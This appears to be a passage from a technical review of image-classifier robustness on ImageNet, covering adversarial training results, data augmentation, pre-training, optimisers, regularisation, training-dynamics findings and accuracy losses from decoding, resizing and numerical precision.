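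| Network | Before MeanSparse | After, AutoAttack | After, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

All three networks end up slightly below where they started. On ImageNet, the reported gain from MeanSparse was only 0.08 points, from 59.56% to 59.64%, and is unlikely to hold up under a similar test.

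*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a more typical picture, summarising the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks on RobustBench. They average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. On clean images, they are on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The ten most robust networks are also more accurate than the rest on clean images, averaging 77.9%.

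RobustBench is no longer a reliable guide to the current record on ImageNet, since the newest networks in Bunzel's breakdown by year date from 2024. Its leading entries are also not all independent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks as of February 2025 and had to exclude seven: the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained by Liu and colleagues, their smaller versions, and three networks that other researchers had built on them. ConvNeXt and Swin dominate the top of the list partly because one well-tuned training recipe appears there several times.

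## Augmentation, pre-training data, optimisers and regularisation

Unlike adversarial training, the other techniques that Tang and colleagues tested don't create training images by attacking the network. Some alter or add training images, while others change how the optimiser updates the weights or keep the network from memorising its training set. Several mattered much more for a transformer or an MLP-Mixer than for a ResNet, and none helped every architecture against every kind of noise.

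### How Mixup and AugMix work

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced in *mixup* (2017), trains a network on blends of two pictures. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are pictures and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, written as lists of 1,000 target probabilities, the new training example is

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

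A blend of 70% dog picture and 30% car picture therefore has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "car". The constant $\alpha$ controls how thoroughly the pictures mix, and Mixup turns into ordinary training as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Tang and colleagues set it to 0.2, a mild setting at which one picture makes up more than 90% of the blend about two-thirds of the time.

Mixup encourages predictions that change steadily from one example to another. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the input is either −1 or 1, and the positive label occurs a quarter of the time at −1 and three-quarters of the time at 1. Ordinary training of the model $\sigma(b+wx)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, reproduces these frequencies with $b=0$ and $w=\log 3$. Mixup adds inputs $u$ between −1 and 1, whose average target lies on the straight line $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{u}{4}$.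 The S-shaped curve $\sigma(u\log 3)$ is above this line for positive $u$ and below it for negative $u$, so training with Mixup gives a smaller $w$. The model's slope is then gentler, but it predicts less than three-quarters at $x=1$ and so loses some accuracy on the original data. Large networks are more flexible than this model, and *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that under mild conditions a sufficiently flexible classifier trained with Mixup also fits the original data, though the paper constructs a case in which this fails.

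AugMix combines distorted copies of a single picture. For each training picture, it works as follows:

1. Make three copies and apply a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotation or shearing, to each.
2. Blend the three results, using random weights that add up to one.
3. Blend the outcome with the original picture, again in random proportions.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered version, then run the original and both versions through the network.

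According to *AugMix* (2019), applying many operations in one long chain quickly degrades a picture, whereas blending several short chains gives variety without this damage. A consistency loss then penalises the network for treating the three pictures differently. Let $p$, $p'$ and $p''$ be the network's probabilities for the original and the two altered versions, and let $m$ be their average. The total loss is

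$$L = -\log p_y + \frac{\beta}{3}\Big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\text{KL}(p'\,\|\,m)+\text{KL}(p''\,\|\,m)\Big], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{m_c}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the consistency term. The bracket divided by three is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions agree. With two classes, suppose the network gives the right class 90% on the original and 70% and 20% on the altered versions. The average is 60% and the divergence is 0.19. If the network had given 60% each time, the divergence would be zero. This term rewards agreement only, and the cross-entropy on the original picture teaches the network which answer is correct.

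### A small gain for ResNet and a large one for the Mixer

Tang and colleagues found that augmentation improved robustness to natural noise in most cases, and that ViT and the Mixer gained more than the CNNs. AugMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 41.4 to 44.3, but raised Mixer-B/16's from 26.6 to 40.3. The Mixer may gain more because it has almost no built-in assumptions about images and overfits when it sees only lightly altered ones. AugMix also makes the network process three times as many images as ordinary training does. Some of the Mixer's gain could come from this extra computation, and training the Mixer without AugMix for three times as long would show how much.

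The ResNet result agrees with newer work. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 72.8%, a gain of about three points of accuracy. The paper's ordinary ResNet-50 has a plain accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C. This is close to RobustART's 41.4, which is further evidence that RobustART's scores are plain accuracies.

Augmentation usually lowered worst-case attack robustness in RobustART. The heavily augmented A1, A2 and A3 recipes that Hesse and colleagues tested are a possible exception, though they also changed the optimiser and the training objective. Mixup improved robustness to system noise, while AugMix reduced it.

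### The frequency account

One explanation for why augmentation helps against some changes and not others starts from the fact that any picture is a sum of waves. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground. High frequencies are fine texture, sharp edges and pixel noise. Yin and colleagues used this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) to map a network's weaknesses. They added a single wave $U_{u,v}$ of fixed strength $r$ to every test picture and recorded the error,

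$$E(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i + r\,U_{u,v}) \neq y_i\big)$$

then repeated this for each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies $(u,v)$.

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training and adding random noise to the training images both make a network more robust to corruptions concentrated at high frequencies and less robust to those at low frequencies. This fits the view that adversarially trained networks rely on coarse shapes. Such networks cope better with pixel noise, which corrupts fine detail, and with blur, which removes it, but worse with fog and low contrast. Yin and colleagues suggested more varied augmentation as a remedy and found that AutoAugment, a set of distortions that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images, did very well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

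AugMix fits this suggestion because its operations change a picture's geometry and colours as well as its detail. The suggestion explains less well why augmentation lowers robustness to attacks. Rotating a picture or blending it with another does little to make a network less sensitive to tiny high-frequency changes, so the suggestion predicts no improvement against attacks, but Tang and colleagues measured a decline, which must have a further cause.

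A large evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), cited in *Suppress and Diversify*, also casts doubt on explanations of this type more broadly. It found that several assumptions linking robustness to a network's biases do not hold. A network's sensitivity to certain frequencies may accompany its robustness without causing it.

### Similarity between augmentations and test corruptions

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie raise the simpler possibility that augmentation helps most on corruptions that resemble it. They represented image changes as points in a feature space and measured the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of many sampled augmentations. Error tended to be lower when this distance was shorter. They then assembled ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those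 in ImageNet-C, and recent augmentation methods did considerably worse on it. If they are right, a method can rank higher on ImageNet-C because its augmentations happen to resemble the test corruptions.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s for three more epochs on ImageNet pictures, half of which were overlaid with a semi-transparent mask of geometric shapes. The networks became more robust to masks with different shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours.

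Results on ImageNet-C̄ partly support the case for augmentation. The figures below are for ResNet-50, and the last two columns are mean corruption errors, so lower is better. The rows for AutoAugment and CutMix come from *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* by Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), who also wrote *Suppress and Diversify*.

| Added to training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
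|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| CutMix | 76.9% | 76.9 | 76.4 |

AugMix lowers the error by 3.9 points on ImageNet-C and 4.6 on ImageNet-C̄, so it also helps beyond the benchmark its designers used. They excluded operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes in contrast and brightness. TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each picture and includes those changes, lowers the error by 6.4 points on ImageNet-C but only 3.9 on ImageNet-C̄. Mixup helps more on ImageNet-C̄, where it lowers the error by 8.0 points, compared with 5.0 on ImageNet-C. The best method on one benchmark is therefore not the best on the other, which supports Mintun, Kirillov and Xie's warning about relying on ImageNet-C alone. Differences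 of about one point mean little here, because the second paper's AugMix network has errors of 71.7 and 74.0, roughly a point lower than in the table.

The method that *Suppress and Diversify* proposes seems more exposed to the same objection. It starts from the filters in a network's first stage and asks how much each filter's response changes when corruption $h$ changes the picture:

$$D = \frac{\|P(x)-P(h(x))\|}{\|x-h(x)\|}$$

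Here $P(x)$ is the filter's response to picture $x$. When Yang and colleagues switched off the first-stage filters in a ResNet-18 one half at a time, the network lost less accuracy under corruption if it kept the filters with the smaller $D$. Their training method therefore identifies the more stable half of the filters during the first few epochs, keeps them, and replaces the others with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies.

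Adding the method to AugMix lowers the error on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raises it on ImageNet-C̄ from 74.8 to 75.4. The method selects filters by comparing clean images with corrupted ones, so the benefit might depend on how closely those corruptions resemble those in the test set.

### Pre-training on ImageNet-21K

Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 for 100 epochs on ImageNet-21K, which has 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 classes, and then for 30 epochs on ImageNet-1K.

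| Measure | ResNet-50, without → with | ViT-B/16, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C score | 41.4 → 42.7 | 29.9 → 50.2 |
| ImageNet-A accuracy | 2.1% → 8.1% | 3.8% → 23.1% |

On corrupted images, the ViT started more than 11 points below the ResNet and finished 7.5 points above it. Robustness to worst-case attacks and to system noise fell for both networks. The drop in worst-case attack robustness is consistent with what Hesse and colleagues found for transformers.

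Part of the ViT's gain may come from longer training rather than the new images. Counting repeats, the pre-trained networks processed about 1.46 billion images and the others 128 million. A ViT learns slowly under the aligned recipe, so longer training on ImageNet-1K would probably have helped too. But ViT-B/16 reached only 40.5 with dropout and 41.5 with the whole tuned recipe, compared with 50.2 with pre-training, which suggests that the extra data contributed something that regularisation could not. AugMix helped the ResNet more on corrupted images than pre-training did, even though pre-training involved 11 times as much training on a far more varied dataset. Tang and colleagues tested only one network from each family, so their results don't show whether larger CNNs would gain more.

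### More data or a larger network?

ImageNet-21K is small by current standards. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 published networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested them on colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, inserted objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. For each test they computed the attack success rate, the percentage of correctly classified pictures that the network misclassifies after the change. Averaged over the tests, it fell with the number of training images $n$ roughly as

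$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\log_{10} n$$

so ten times as much data went with a success rate about three points lower. However, networks trained on more data also tend to be larger, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. With the number of weights $w$ included, the fit becomes

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} n - 12.53\log_{10} w$$

If the number of images grows about 18,000-fold, from 1.2 million to 22 billion, the first equation predicts that the success rate will fall by 13.5 points. The second predicts a fall of only 2 points for a network of fixed size. Most of the apparent benefit of data may therefore be due to network size.

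The coefficients are only correlations among downloaded networks, which differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. Data quality seems to matter a great deal. DINOv2-G, a transformer with 1.1 billion weights, learned from 142 million carefully selected images and had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP networks of similar size, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, came close but did not beat it. Most networks trained with CLIP on captioned web images did worse than the amount of data would suggest, although more data nearly always helped for any one CLIP architecture.

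Despite its title, the study is mainly about what RobustART calls natural noise. It tests no gradient-based attacks, which Zimmerli and colleagues leave to future work, so its results don't contradict the finding that pre-training on ImageNet-21K lowers WCAR. The best evidence that data can help against such attacks comes from AdvXL, which trained on a billion images but used adversarial training throughout.

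### AdamW and the lightweight CNNs

Unlike SGD, AdamW adjusts step sizes so that weights with small and large gradients change by similar amounts. It applies weight decay separately from this adjustment, so all weights decay at the same rate.

Replacing SGD with AdamW had opposite effects on two groups of CNNs. ResNet-50 and RegNetX-3200M, a CNN of ordinary size, usually became less robust to all three kinds of noise. The lightweight MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 became more robust to all of them. For the MobileNetV3 with 1.4 times the usual number of channels, Tang and colleagues report these figures:

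| Measure | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial robustness, PGD | 11.4% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet-C score | 30.2 | 36.5 |

Higher clean accuracy accounts for only part of the improvement. If the ImageNet-C scores are plain accuracies, the network keeps 44% of its clean accuracy on corrupted pictures with SGD and 50% with AdamW. The PGD figure nearly doubles, even though it excludes pictures that the network misclassifies without an attack.

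MobileNetV3 may need AdamW because its layers differ so much. In a depth-wise convolution, each filter has few weights and operates on one channel, while the surrounding layers combine many channels. Gradients could therefore vary widely in size between layers, which would make a single SGD learning rate a poor fit. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They list one set of learning rates for each optimiser, so a better learning rate for SGD might narrow the gap. Their advice to train lightweight networks with AdamW is reasonable, but it is based on results from only two architectures.

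### Label smoothing and the question of gradient masking

With label smoothing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is smallest when the network's probabilities match the smoothed targets. The correct class's score then exceeds each of the others by

$$\log\frac{0.9001}{0.0001} \approx 9.1$$

In RobustART, label smoothing improved robustness to attacks in most cases and had little effect on robustness to natural and system noise. The largest reported gain was for Mixer-B/16, whose robustness to PGD at 2/255 rose from 0.2% to 8.3%. This gain is suspect because the other ordinarily trained networks have almost no worst-case robustness at that perturbation size.

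Smoothing removes one cause of gradient masking, the near-zero gradients of an overconfident network. When the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss gradient with respect to that class's score is −0.1, which is large enough for PGD to follow. For this reason, PGD should work better on the smoothed Mixer than on the ordinary one.

But smoothing could weaken PGD in another way. A well-smoothed network gives all 999 wrong classes nearly equal probability, so the gradient initially pushes the image towards all of them at once. An attack needs only one wrong class to succeed, and PGD may use up some of its 20 steps before it finds a good candidate. AutoAttack avoids this problem by including attacks that target one wrong class at a time.

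The baseline makes the result harder to interpret. According to RobustART's appendix, the aligned recipe already includes label smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ for all human-designed networks, while the main text mentions it only for the supernets. The aligned Mixer's WCAR at the middle budgets is 0.099%. There are two ways to read these numbers:

- **The aligned Mixer had label smoothing.** Then the 8.3% belongs to the aligned Mixer and the 0.2% to a version without smoothing. Of the pictures that survived PGD, about 99 in 100 fell to one of the other attacks. This would point to masking, although the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks search different sets of changes and may explain some of the drop.
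- **The aligned Mixer had no label smoothing.** Then its 0.2% under PGD fits well with 0.1% under all nine attacks, but there is no worst-case figure for the smoothed Mixer.

Neither reading justifies treating 8.3% as real robustness. Tang and colleagues state that smoothing helped against adversarial noise in general, which is some evidence against pure masking because the attacks they used include AutoAttack. The smoothed Mixer's accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 would settle the question.

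### Dropout and weight averaging

Dropout switches off each unit with probability $q$ at every training step and enlarges the others to compensate:

$$\tilde{h}_i = \frac{r_i}{1-q}\,h_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } q\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-q\end{cases}$$

The network cannot rely on any single unit and has to spread the evidence over many. At test time all units are active.

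Dropout raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet-C score from 29.9 to 40.5, and it made both ViT-B/16 and the Mixer more robust to every kind of natural noise and to system noise. Its effect on the CNNs' robustness to natural and system noise was unclear. Similarly, in the 2026 results, dropout barely changed ResNet-50's ImageNet-C error, which was 76.4 with it and 76.7 for the ordinary network. Dropout slightly reduced adversarial robustness in most cases for all families. The pattern suggests that ViT-B/16 overfits under the aligned recipe, which omits dropout, and that the ResNet does not. A better recipe would therefore probably shrink dropout's benefit.

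Weight averaging uses a smoothed copy $\bar{w}$ of the weights for testing. Training continues as usual on $w$, and after each step

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9999\,\bar{w} + 0.0001\,w$$

SGD keeps moving around a low region of the loss because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and the average of the weights it visits lies nearer the middle of that region. RobustART's appendix describes a related method, stochastic weight averaging, which averages points visited at a constant or cyclical learning rate, but the decay it lists, 0.9999, fits the running average above.

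Weight averaging made CNNs more robust to attacks, especially weak ones, and slightly less robust to natural noise. RegNetX-3200M's robustness to MIM at 0.5/255 rose from 19.6% to 24.2%, while the robustness of ViT-B/16 and the Mixer changed little. The RegNetX gain is surprisingly large, because the average covers only about the last 10,000 steps, or four epochs at a batch size of 512. In the last four epochs of a cosine schedule, the learning rate is below 0.4% of its starting value, so the weights hardly move and their average should be close to the final weights. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether the gain is reliable.

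### Techniques with no clear effect

Tang and colleagues found no evident effect from distillation, self-supervised training or weight re-parameterisation. They tested these on very few networks.

| Technique | Networks tested |
|---|---|
| Mixup, AugMix, label smoothing, weight averaging | ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV3, ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 |
| AdamW in place of SGD | ResNet-50, RegNetX-3200M, ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV3 |
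| Dropout | EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV3, ViT-B/16, Mixer-B/16 |
| ImageNet-21K pre-training | ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 |
| Weight re-parameterisation | RepVGG-A0, RepVGG-B3 |
| Distillation | ResNet-18 |
| Self-supervised training | ResNet-50 |

Everything RobustART reports about how these techniques affect transformers comes from ViT-B/16, and everything about MLP-Mixers comes from Mixer-B/16.

The distillation experiment trained a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 as its teacher. This was a weak test because the teacher belonged to the same family and had no special robustness to pass on. Bai and colleagues used teachers from a different family and also found that a student's robustness to corruption depended more on its own architecture than on its teacher.

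For self-supervised training, Tang and colleagues used MoCo v2, which makes two altered versions of each picture and trains the network to recognise that they belong together. If $q$ is the network's output vector for one version, $k_+$ the vector for the other, and the remaining $k_i$ come from different pictures, the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{q\cdot k_+/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar vectors. Training lasted 200 epochs with this loss and another 100 with labels. The long second stage may have erased any difference. Among the networks of Zimmerli and colleagues, the average attack success rate was 28.4% after self-supervised training and 34.3% after supervised training, but the self-supervised group includes the large DINOv2 networks. They conclude that the type of training matters less than network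 size and the quality of the data.

Merging the parallel paths of a trained RepVGG changes its output only by rounding error, so re-parameterisation could hardly have had an effect if the test compared the same trained model before and after merging.

### Robustness early in training

Data augmentation may make a network more robust while hardly changing the robustness of its early layers. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang and colleagues attached linear classifiers to different layers of a ResNet-50 and compared their accuracy on clean and corrupted images. AugMix and Mixup narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy at layers 40 and 49 but hardly changed it at layers 1 and 10.

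Yang and colleagues then followed a ResNet-18 through training and compared each stage's responses to clean and corrupted versions of the same picture. In the network's first stages, the two sets of responses were most alike early in training and then diverged, which Yang and colleagues call "robustness fading". The deeper stages showed no such decline. They tested two ways of preventing the fading. One freezes the first layers early and trains only the rest. The other trains all the layers for a while, resets the first ones to an earlier state, and then trains those at a very low learning rate while the rest continue. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and 43.1% with resetting. These gains are about as large as AugMix's, and neither method uses altered pictures.

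The effect of resetting depends on architecture. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, resetting lowered WideResNet-50's average corruption error by 11.5 points. MobileNetV2 improved by at most 1.6 points, and MobileViT-S, a small network that combines convolution with attention, by at most 1.3.

One of the paper's own tests casts doubt on the idea that robust first layers emerge during training. Yang and colleagues froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different epochs from 0 to 40, and robustness to corruption declined slightly as the epoch got later. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights. If random filters do at least as well as those from early training, the network has not learned anything robust that later training destroys. A simpler description would be that training makes the first layers more sensitive to corruption from the start.

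The benefit is also narrower than it appears from the ImageNet-C results. The next table shows the changes, in points, when Yang and colleagues added their methods to ResNet-50s that already used augmentation, label smoothing or dropout. Each figure is an average over four or five networks, and a negative change in error is an improvement.

| Method | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error |
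|---|---|---|---|
| *Suppress and Diversify* | −1.5 | −3.5 | +0.2 |
| Freezing the first layers | −1.8 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| Resetting the first layers | −2.2 | −2.8 | +0.2 |

All three methods reduce the error on ImageNet-C but barely change it on ImageNet-C̄. Freezing and resetting use no corrupted pictures, so similarity between training and test corruptions can't explain their pattern. The frequency account explains it better. Seven of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are noise or blur, and Yang and colleagues' frequency maps show that freezing and resetting lower the error mainly at middle and high frequencies. First layers that respond less to fine detail would help with those corruptions and do little for others. The methods' settings may also happen to suit ImageNet-C.

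Yang and colleagues tested only natural corruptions, but they point to a related pattern in adversarial training called robust overfitting, in which robustness to attacks peaks partway through training and then falls. RobustART compares finished networks, so it cannot show whether CNNs and transformers lose robustness at different points in training.

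## System noise: decoding, resizing and numerical precision

Two benchmarks measure how much accuracy ImageNet classifiers lose to system noise. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced ImageNet-S, which contains ImageNet images decoded with three decoders and resized with six methods. RobustART includes a version with seven resizing methods. *SysNoise* (2023) adds colour conversion, pooling and low-precision arithmetic. A single mismatch between training and deployment usually lowers a network's accuracy by a point or two, and all of them together lower ResNet-50's by nearly four points.

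### From a JPEG file to a prediction

Most photographs reach a classifier as JPEG files. A JPEG file describes each 8 × 8 block of a picture as a sum of 64 wave patterns and stores the strength of each wave, rounded to save space. Software then turns the file into a prediction:

1. Read the strengths, add up the waves to recover the pixels, and convert the result to red, green and blue (RGB) values.
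2. Resize the picture, to 256 × 256 pixels in ImageNet-S, and crop the central 224 × 224.
3. Run the network in whatever arithmetic the hardware supports, and choose the class with the highest score.

Adding up the waves takes most of the computation in decoding. If $F(k,l)$ is the strength of a wave, the pixel at position $(m,n)$ of the block is given by the inverse discrete cosine transform:

$$b(m,n) = \sum_{k=0}^{7}\sum_{l=0}^{7} \alpha_k\,\alpha_l\,F(k,l)\cos\frac{(2m+1)\pi k}{16}\cos\frac{(2n+1)\pi l}{16}$$

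with $\alpha_0 = \sqrt{1/8}$ and all other $\alpha_k = 1/2$. Some libraries compute this sum exactly, while others use a faster approximation. If the exact sum is 127.4 and the approximation gives 127.6, one decoder outputs 127 and the other 128.

Engineers often choose a decoder for its speed. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) ranks decoders by throughput, and its mixed test set leaves out 276 WhatsApp pictures because some decoders reject them. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026) times eight routes from a file to a graphics card that use five decoders in total. One route has a fast mode that can change arithmetic precision.

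Resizing computes values for pixels that don't exist in the original image. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel, bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four around the new position, and bicubic interpolation fits a smooth surface through 16. A quarter of the way from a pixel with value 40 to one with value 200, nearest-neighbour interpolation gives 40 and bilinear gives 80.

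Two libraries can also produce different results with the same resizing method. Suppose software shrinks a row of six alternating black and white pixels to three. The centre of each new pixel falls on the border between a black pixel and a white one, so the rounding rule decides which to copy. Wang and colleagues built a 6 × 6 picture that the library Pillow shrinks to solid black and the library OpenCV shrinks to solid white. They describe system noise as changing a pixel by at most one brightness level, but their own example shows that resizing can change it by more.

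Colour conversion adds rounding errors of its own. Many hardware decoders work in YUV, a format that separates brightness ($Y$) from colour ($U$ and $V$):

$$\begin{aligned} Y &= 0.257R + 0.504G + 0.098B + 16\\ U &= -0.148R - 0.291G + 0.439B + 128\\ V &= 0.439R - 0.368G - 0.071B + 128 \end{aligned}$$

An orange-brown pixel with RGB values (180, 120, 60) becomes (129, 93, 159) in YUV after rounding. Converting it back gives (181, 120, 61). Hardware usually keeps only one $U$ and one $V$ value for each 2 × 2 block of pixels, which also blurs the colours.

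Inside the network, the output size of a pooling layer depends on how the software rounds a fraction. For an input of width $W$, a window of width $K$, padding $P$ on each side and a step of $S$, the output width is

$$O = \left\lfloor\frac{W-K+2P}{S}\right\rfloor + 1$$

ResNet's pooling layer has $W=112$, $K=3$, $P=1$ and $S=2$, so the fraction is 55.5, and rounding down makes the output 56 wide. Some hardware rounds up instead (ceiling mode), which makes the output 57 wide. The extra row and column make the later layers' grids 29, 15 and 8 wide instead of 28, 14 and 7. ResNet then averages over 64 positions instead of the 49 used in training.

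The last source of error is numerical precision. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), which store 23 binary digits after the leading one. Half precision (FP16) stores 10, so rounding changes a typical value by at most about 0.05%. Eight-bit integers (INT8) are much coarser, because they divide a layer's whole range of values into 256 levels. With a scale $s$ and an offset $z$, a value $x$ becomes

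$$\hat{x} = s\Big(\operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{round}(x/s)+z,\,-128,\,127\big)-z\Big)$$

If the values run from −4 to 4, each level is about 0.031 wide, and a response of 0.01 turns into zero.

### Scoring stability by standard deviation

Tang and colleagues score robustness to system noise by the negative standard deviation (NSD) of accuracy. If a network has accuracies $a_1,\dots,a_n$ under $n$ versions of the preprocessing, with mean $\bar{a}$, then

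$$\text{NSD} = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar{a})^2}$$

The best possible score is zero. Wang and colleagues give these accuracies for a ResNet-50:

| | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.76% | 77.40% | 77.74% |
| OpenCV | 76.73% | 78.00% | 77.86% |

The mean is 77.41%, the squared differences from it add up to about 1.53, and $\sqrt{1.53/5} \approx 0.55$, so the NSD is about −0.55. (The mean printed in the paper, 66.4%, is the sum of the six divided by seven, but the printed deviation is correct.)

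The NSD depends on which operations are included. The same ResNet-50 gets between 77.38% and 77.41% with each of the three decoders, close to the mean for resizing. Adding these three results to the six for resizing improves the NSD to −0.44, although the network is no more stable. RobustART and ImageNet-S use different sets of resizing methods, so their scores are not directly comparable.

A worse flaw is that the NSD, like the flip probability on ImageNet-P, gives a perfect score to a classifier that assigns every image the same label. Relative measures have the same weakness. *RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the accuracy lost to corruption by clean accuracy, and the result for such a classifier would also be zero.

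The NSD also does not reflect changes that cancel out. Suppose a model misclassifies images 1 to 10 out of 100 with one decoder and images 11 to 20 with another. Accuracy is 90% with both, so the NSD is zero, but a fifth of the images are classified correctly with only one of the decoders.

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, showed that this happens in practice. They mounted five phones in front of a screen in a dark room, photographed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles, and classified the photographs with one MobileNetV2. Accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. They then measured instability, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly in at least one environment and incorrectly in at least one other. Writing $c_{i,s}=1$ if picture $i$ is classified correctly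 in environment $s$ and 0 otherwise, it is

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_s c_{i,s} - \min_s c_{i,s}\Big)$$

Between 14% and 17% of the pictures were unstable. The phones differ in both camera and software, but a narrower experiment gave a similar result. When Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photographs as JPEGs at three quality settings, accuracy was 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%. The NSD was about −0.25, better than the ResNet-50's, but 7.6% of the pictures were unstable. Differences in processors and operating systems were not a significant source of instability.

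*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) uses a stricter criterion that needs no correct labels. It counts any difference between two systems' predictions for the same model and picture as an inconsistency. It also searches for small changes to a picture that alter the deployed system's prediction but not the reference system's. A developer who tests only the reference system would not detect the altered prediction.

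### Losses by architecture

*SysNoise* reports the accuracy lost relative to the training setup, rather than a standard deviation. The networks were trained on images decoded and resized with DALI, Nvidia's data-loading library. The next table shows the losses in percentage points. The decoding and resizing losses are averages over several methods, and the last column shows the loss from all mismatches that apply to the network combined.

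| Network | Clean accuracy | Decoding | Resizing | Colour | INT8 | Ceiling mode | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.4% | 0.41 | 4.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 | – | 9.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.1% | 1.39 | 1.48 | 0.07 | 0.77 | – | 5.03 |
| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 4.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.24 | 3.95 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 | – | 2.32 |
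| ViT-B | 84.6% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.12 | – | 2.89 |
| Swin-B | 83.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.55 | – | 3.59 |

These losses are large enough to cancel the benefit of a bigger network. With all the mismatches combined, ResNet-50's accuracy falls to 72.4%, below the 73.6% that ResNet-34 reaches with none. EfficientNet-B4 falls below B3, which needs less than half the computation. MCUNet, a tiny CNN for microcontrollers, loses 9.3 points from the worst resizing method alone, which is nearly all of its combined loss. FP16 lowers no network's accuracy by more than 0.05 points.

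Swin is the least sensitive to decoding, but it loses about a point from colour conversion, whereas no CNN in the benchmark loses more than 0.26. Attention may not be the cause of this larger loss, because the networks follow their original training recipes, and the ViT-B here is 18 points more accurate on clean images than the ViT-B/16 that Tang and colleagues trained with the aligned recipe. Ceiling mode also complicates the comparison. It affects only networks with a suitable pooling layer, so it adds to ResNet-50's combined loss but not to EfficientNet's or the transformers'.

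Larger networks in a family usually lose less accuracy from decoding and resizing. The average resizing loss falls from 1.70 points for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.45 for B4, a steeper drop than from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 (1.01 to 0.62). Input size may contribute to the steeper drop, because the software shrinks each photograph less for the larger EfficientNets, which makes the choice of resizing method matter less. Input size could also help explain why EfficientNet-B4 leads RobustART's ranking for system noise, though nobody has tested this.

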